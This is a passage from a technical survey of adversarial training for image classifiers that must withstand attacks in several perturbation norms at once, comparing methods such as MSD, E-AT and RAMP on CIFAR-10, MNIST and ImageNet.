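x₁, …, x_d are independent and normal, with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d

The feature x₀ usually equals the label. Each of the other features is almost useless for predicting the label, but their sum can be very reliable. With d = 3,072 and α = 3, for example, η is only 0.054, yet the sign of the sum matches the label 99.9% of the time.

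A classifier that uses only x₀ withstands any l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an attacker can fool it with an l1 perturbation just above 1, all of it on x₀. If a classifier uses only the sum, an l1 attacker has to change the sum by about 166, but an l-infinity attacker only has to shift every weak feature by 2η, or 0.11, which makes them indistinguishable from the weak features of the other class.

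Using all the features doesn't help if the attacker has a budget of 2η in l-infinity and 2 in l1. The l-infinity attack can shift the weak features of an input with label +1, so that x₀ looks like class +1 and the rest look like class −1. The l1 attack can produce the same pattern from an input with label −1 by reversing its x₀. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but different labels, so a classifier that does well on one must do badly on the other.

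Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on these inputs. Let b be the probability that it answers +1 on the mirror-image inputs, where x₀ looks like class −1 and the rest like class +1. Then

accuracy under the l-infinity attack = ½(a + 1 − b)

accuracy under the l1 attack = ½(b + 1 − a)

The two accuracies add up to 1, so their average is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The same proof works for l2, because changing x₀ by 2 is a perturbation of length 2 in either norm. Yet a classifier that uses only the sum would keep 84% accuracy against l2 attacks of that size. If the l2 budget is below 1, however, the classifier that uses only x₀ withstands both attacks and is right with probability p₀.

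Real images may not behave this way, and Tramèr and Boneh stress that their task is much simpler than real data. Their example still shows that a trade-off can come from the task itself, in which case better training wouldn't remove it.

### Union accuracy

To compare networks under several norms, most researchers use union accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every permitted attack in every norm. The attacker can choose a different norm for each picture and needs only one success. Here are five invented pictures and the network's answer under the best attack in each norm:

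| Picture | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The network is 80% accurate in every norm, but its union accuracy is only 40% because the attacks succeed on different pictures. If they had all succeeded on the same picture, union accuracy would have been 80%.

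In practice, the difference between union accuracy and the lowest single-norm accuracy is usually smaller. The CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein trained on l2 attacks alone had a union accuracy of 20.9%, about 4 points below its accuracy against l1 attacks, its lowest for any single norm. The lowest accuracy that Araujo and colleagues used to rank defences is therefore only an upper bound on union accuracy.

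*Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness differently, as the average of the l-infinity and l2 accuracies. For the invented pictures that average is 80%, although only 60% of them withstand both attacks, so the paper's results aren't comparable with the others here.

### Training on the average or the worst attack

Tramèr and Boneh tested two strategies in which the defender attacks each training image once in every norm. With the "avg" strategy, the defender trains on all the attacked versions, and with the "max" strategy only on the one with the highest loss. MAT-Max is the max strategy for two norms. Both strategies need computation in proportion to the number of norms.

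Their CIFAR-10 test used budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity and about 7.8 in l1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| l1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Avg | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If one network matched each single-norm network in its own norm, its union accuracy could be as high as 66.2%. The max strategy fell 5 points short of that. It lost a similar amount in l-infinity and a little less in l1, so the trade-off on real pictures is much milder than in the theorem. Both multi-norm networks reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest they may have memorised examples because they couldn't learn features that withstand both attacks.

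The results were much worse on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh counted a C&W example as a success only if it was within the l2 limit of 2, which makes the comparison with PGD fair. They also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent under l2 attacks.

| MNIST network | PGD | C&W | Boundary Attack | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 training | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
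| l-infinity training | 78.1 | 78.4 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| Max, three norms | 75.7 | 71.8 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

With the limit in place, C&W and PGD give almost identical results on the network trained in l2. In the February comparison, which had no limit, the results were 52% against PGD and 0% against C&W. The close match here supports the view that the missing limit caused those zeros.

Both gradient attacks failed badly on the network trained in l-infinity. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the l-infinity budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so small changes to them have no effect and their gradient is zero. An l2 attacker can raise some pixels above 0.3, but the gradient doesn't show which ones to raise. This probably also explains why Brendel and colleagues found much closer adversarial examples than C&W did on an MNIST network with the same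 kind of training. Adversarial training can therefore mislead C&W, as noise can.

The networks trained on all three norms learned the same trick. The max strategy reached a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that training on gradient attacks alone may not be enough on MNIST.

### Multi steepest descent

With the max strategy, each attack works alone and can't use the extra room that the other norms allow. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merge the attacks into one, which they call multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, the attacker computes the gradient once and makes one candidate for each norm p:

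δₚ = Πₚ( δ + vₚ )

Here vₚ is the best step in the ℓₚ norm and Πₚ projects the result onto the ℓₚ ball. The attacker keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next step from it. An attack can therefore begin with small changes to every pixel value and finish with large changes to a few.

Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4%, avg 34.9% and max 42.1%. Their l2 attacks included C&W and DDN. They also found MSD easier to tune on MNIST, where it exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of the settings they tried, while max exceeded 40% accuracy in only a tenth.

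MSD's lead over max on CIFAR-10 disappeared when Croce and Hein trained the same type of network with all three methods. Max scored 44.0% and MSD 43.9%. The max strategy may have done badly in the earlier test because its training attacks were weak or poorly tuned.

### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein leave out l2 altogether. Their method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), relies on the convex hull argument, by which robustness in l-infinity and l1 should bring robustness in l2 with it. For each batch of pictures, the defender attacks in only one of the two norms, so training costs about the same as for a single norm. When fine-tuning, the defender chooses l1 with probability

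e₁ / (e₁ + e∞)

where e₁ and e∞ are the network's recent error rates under the two attacks. If the network fails on 60% of pictures in l1 and 40% in l-infinity, 60% of the batches use l1.

A few epochs of fine-tuning are enough to make an adversarially trained network more robust to several norms at once. Croce and Hein started with a ResNet-18 trained against l-infinity attacks, which had a union accuracy of 7.7% because it was so weak against l1 attacks. Three epochs of E-AT raised this to 42.2%. Each epoch took 160 seconds, compared with 306 for MSD and 466 for max. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 0% to 21.7%.

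Leaving l2 attacks out of training is risky when the l2 budget exceeds the range the hull argument covers. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raises the l2 budget to 1.5 in one test, where E-AT keeps only 25.5% union accuracy, compared with 35.6% for max.

### Making the failures overlap

Jiang and Singh noticed that fine-tuning an l-infinity network on l1 attacks quickly destroys its l-infinity robustness. RAMP, their method, tries to prevent this by attacking each picture in both norms and adding a penalty to the max strategy's loss:

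L = L_max + λ · L_KL

L_KL measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between the two attacked versions of a picture. It includes only pictures that the network still classifies correctly under the l-infinity attack, so it pushes the l1 predictions towards correct answers. In each layer, RAMP also mixes in updates from ordinary training on clean pictures where they point in roughly the same direction as the adversarial updates.

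They choose the two norms whose balls have the largest volume, and they give l-infinity and l1 as the pair for the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. But the l2 ball of radius 0.5 has a larger volume than the l1 ball of radius 12. The pair is still a sensible choice, because training in either norm transfers poorly to the other.

The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Jiang and Singh took the figures for the older methods from Croce and Hein. SAT chooses one of the three norms at random for each batch.

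| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-norm network in each column | 88.9 | 48.1 | 68.7 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| Avg | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Max | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

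RAMP beats max by 0.6 points, about as much as results vary between training runs. The three best methods are practically tied on this network.

Most of the accuracy loss is in l1, where max and RAMP score about 11 points lower than l1 training. In l2 they lose only about 3 points, and E-AT loses about 2 without training on any l2 attacks. Defending against only l-infinity and l2 is therefore easier than these union accuracies suggest.

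RAMP does better on large networks. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a WideResNet-70-16, which Sven Gowal and colleagues had trained in l-infinity with extra data:

| Accuracy | E-AT | RAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| l-infinity | 54.4 | 54.7 |
| l2 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| l1 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| Union | 51.6 | 53.3 |

RAMP was hardly better than E-AT in any single norm, and 2 points worse in l2. Its union accuracy was higher because attacks in different norms succeeded on more of the same images, as we would expect if the penalty works as intended.

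#### Results from 2026

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to RAMP that discourages correlations between the network's weights. Union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% with a smaller than usual l-infinity budget of 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with a larger than usual l2 budget of 1.5. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports larger gains on other datasets. It uses a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input to different specialised parts. Its union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on a hundred classes of ImageNet, compared with 35.8% for MSD. RAMP's 53.3% is still the highest union accuracy among these methods on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets.

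### Adversarial training and noise at the same budgets

A defender who expects attacks in only one norm can do better with a network trained for that norm. Croce and Hein tested two of Gowal and colleagues' large networks from 2020, both trained with extra data. Later researchers reached higher accuracies with better data augmentation and synthetic training images, so these results are a conservative baseline. The table compares the networks' accuracy, in per cent, with that of noise-based defences.

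| Defence | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity adversarial training | 65.6 | 66.9 | Attacks |
| l2 adversarial training | 43.1 | 81.7 | Attacks |
| RAMP | 54.7 | 74.6 | Attacks |
| Smoothed classifier with l2 attacks and extra data | 25 | 63 | Proof |
| DIGN, lowest reported | 75.7 | – | Attacks |
| Oscillatory network, lowest reported | 70.6 | – | Attacks |

The two noisy networks from 2026 have the highest l-infinity accuracies, but these results are much less reliable than those for adversarial training, because white-box attacks on the noisy networks did worse than attacks with less information. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are easier to test, and Croce and Hein found that two versions of APGD are enough to measure their accuracy well.

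For the l2 norm, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is 19 points below the measured accuracy of l2 adversarial training. A stronger attack could narrow the gap by lowering the measured accuracy, since only the certified accuracy is guaranteed. The table leaves out the single-draw networks in the February comparison because they were tested with a larger l2 budget.

RAMP, which covers three norms, scores 11 points lower in l-infinity and 7 points lower in l2 than networks trained for each of those norms alone. The loss may be smaller with two norms, since MAT-Rand lost 3 points in l-infinity and gained 3 in l2 in the February comparison.

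### Choosing a network at random

A defender could train a separate network against each norm and choose one at random for each prediction, instead of training a single network against all of them. A noisy network does something similar, since each draw of the noise gives a slightly different classifier.

Suppose a defender chooses between two networks at random, with equal probability. If an attacker can fool either network but never both with the same perturbation, each attack succeeds half the time, whereas it would succeed every time against a single known network. If one perturbation fools both, choosing at random doesn't help. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two networks, each robust to one type of attack, may be robust to neither type.

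In *Randomization Matters* (2020), Pinot and colleagues argued from game theory that randomised classifiers can beat deterministic ones under attack. Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag replied in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) that PGD can greatly overstate the robustness of a random ensemble, even when adapted to it. They built a stronger attack that succeeded where PGD had failed. Even when an attacker computes the average gradient of two networks exactly, it can mislead, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out, although following either one would fool a network.

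In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023), Lucas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given random one. The reason is easy to see for two networks. Call the classes plus and minus, and consider two fixed rules:

- answer plus if at least one network does
- answer plus only if both networks do

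If a picture's true class is plus, and some perturbation fools one network but none fools both, the random choice errs half the time, the "at least one" rule never errs, and the "both" rule always does. The two rules' average error equals that of the random choice. This also holds for minus pictures and for perturbations that fool both networks or neither. Over the whole test set, one of the two rules must therefore do at least as well as choosing at random. The defender still has to find out which, and may have to build a classifier that runs both networks for every prediction.

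On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 trained in l-infinity has a union accuracy of 6.3%, and the one trained in l1 has 22.1%. Using each network half the time must give a union accuracy of at least 14%, the average of the two. It can't exceed 53%, because the attacker can fool the l-infinity network on 94% of the pictures and will succeed on those at least half the time. The max strategy's 44.0% lies inside that range, so only a direct test could show which approach is better.

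An attacker who can resubmit a picture needs to fool only one of the two networks, because the defender will eventually choose that one. The random choice would then have at most 6.3% accuracy, while the network trained with the max strategy would still have 44.0%.

### Attacks outside every trained norm

Training on several norms helps somewhat against other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks against eight attacks not used in training any of them. The l0 attack changes a few pixels by any amount, and the patch attack changes a small area. Others add fog, distort the picture elastically or alter its JPEG compression. The table shows percentage accuracy against five of the attacks and against the union of all eight.

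| Training | l0 | Patches | Fog | Elastic | JPEG | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 8.1 | 47.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 7.3 | 21.6 | 36.0 | 59.4 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| l2 | 13.2 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 56.6 | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| l1 | 40.9 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Max | 35.1 | 34.6 | 34.5 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| E-AT | 39.5 | 37.7 | 34.8 | 58.6 | 38.7 | 15.9 |

E-AT nearly doubled the union accuracy of the best single-norm network. It also beat a network trained on a measure of how different two pictures look to people, which scored 8.0%. But an attacker who can choose among the eight attacks still succeeds on 84% of the pictures. Every defended network in the table did worse against fog than the undefended one.

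An attacker can also combine perturbations, and Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that split the perturbation budget between two types. Against a linear classifier, mixing l-infinity and l1 perturbations is no more effective than using the stronger one alone, because the mixture's effect is a weighted average of the two separate effects. On their CIFAR-10 network trained with the max strategy, mixing the two norms lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing l-infinity changes with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though the networks had trained on both types separately.

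Adding attacks to adversarial training doesn't always make a network more robust. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including semantic ones, which change properties of a picture other than individual pixel values. Its researchers took a network trained against l-infinity attacks, fine-tuned it on one attack at a time for three epochs, and measured how its accuracy changed against the others. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones.
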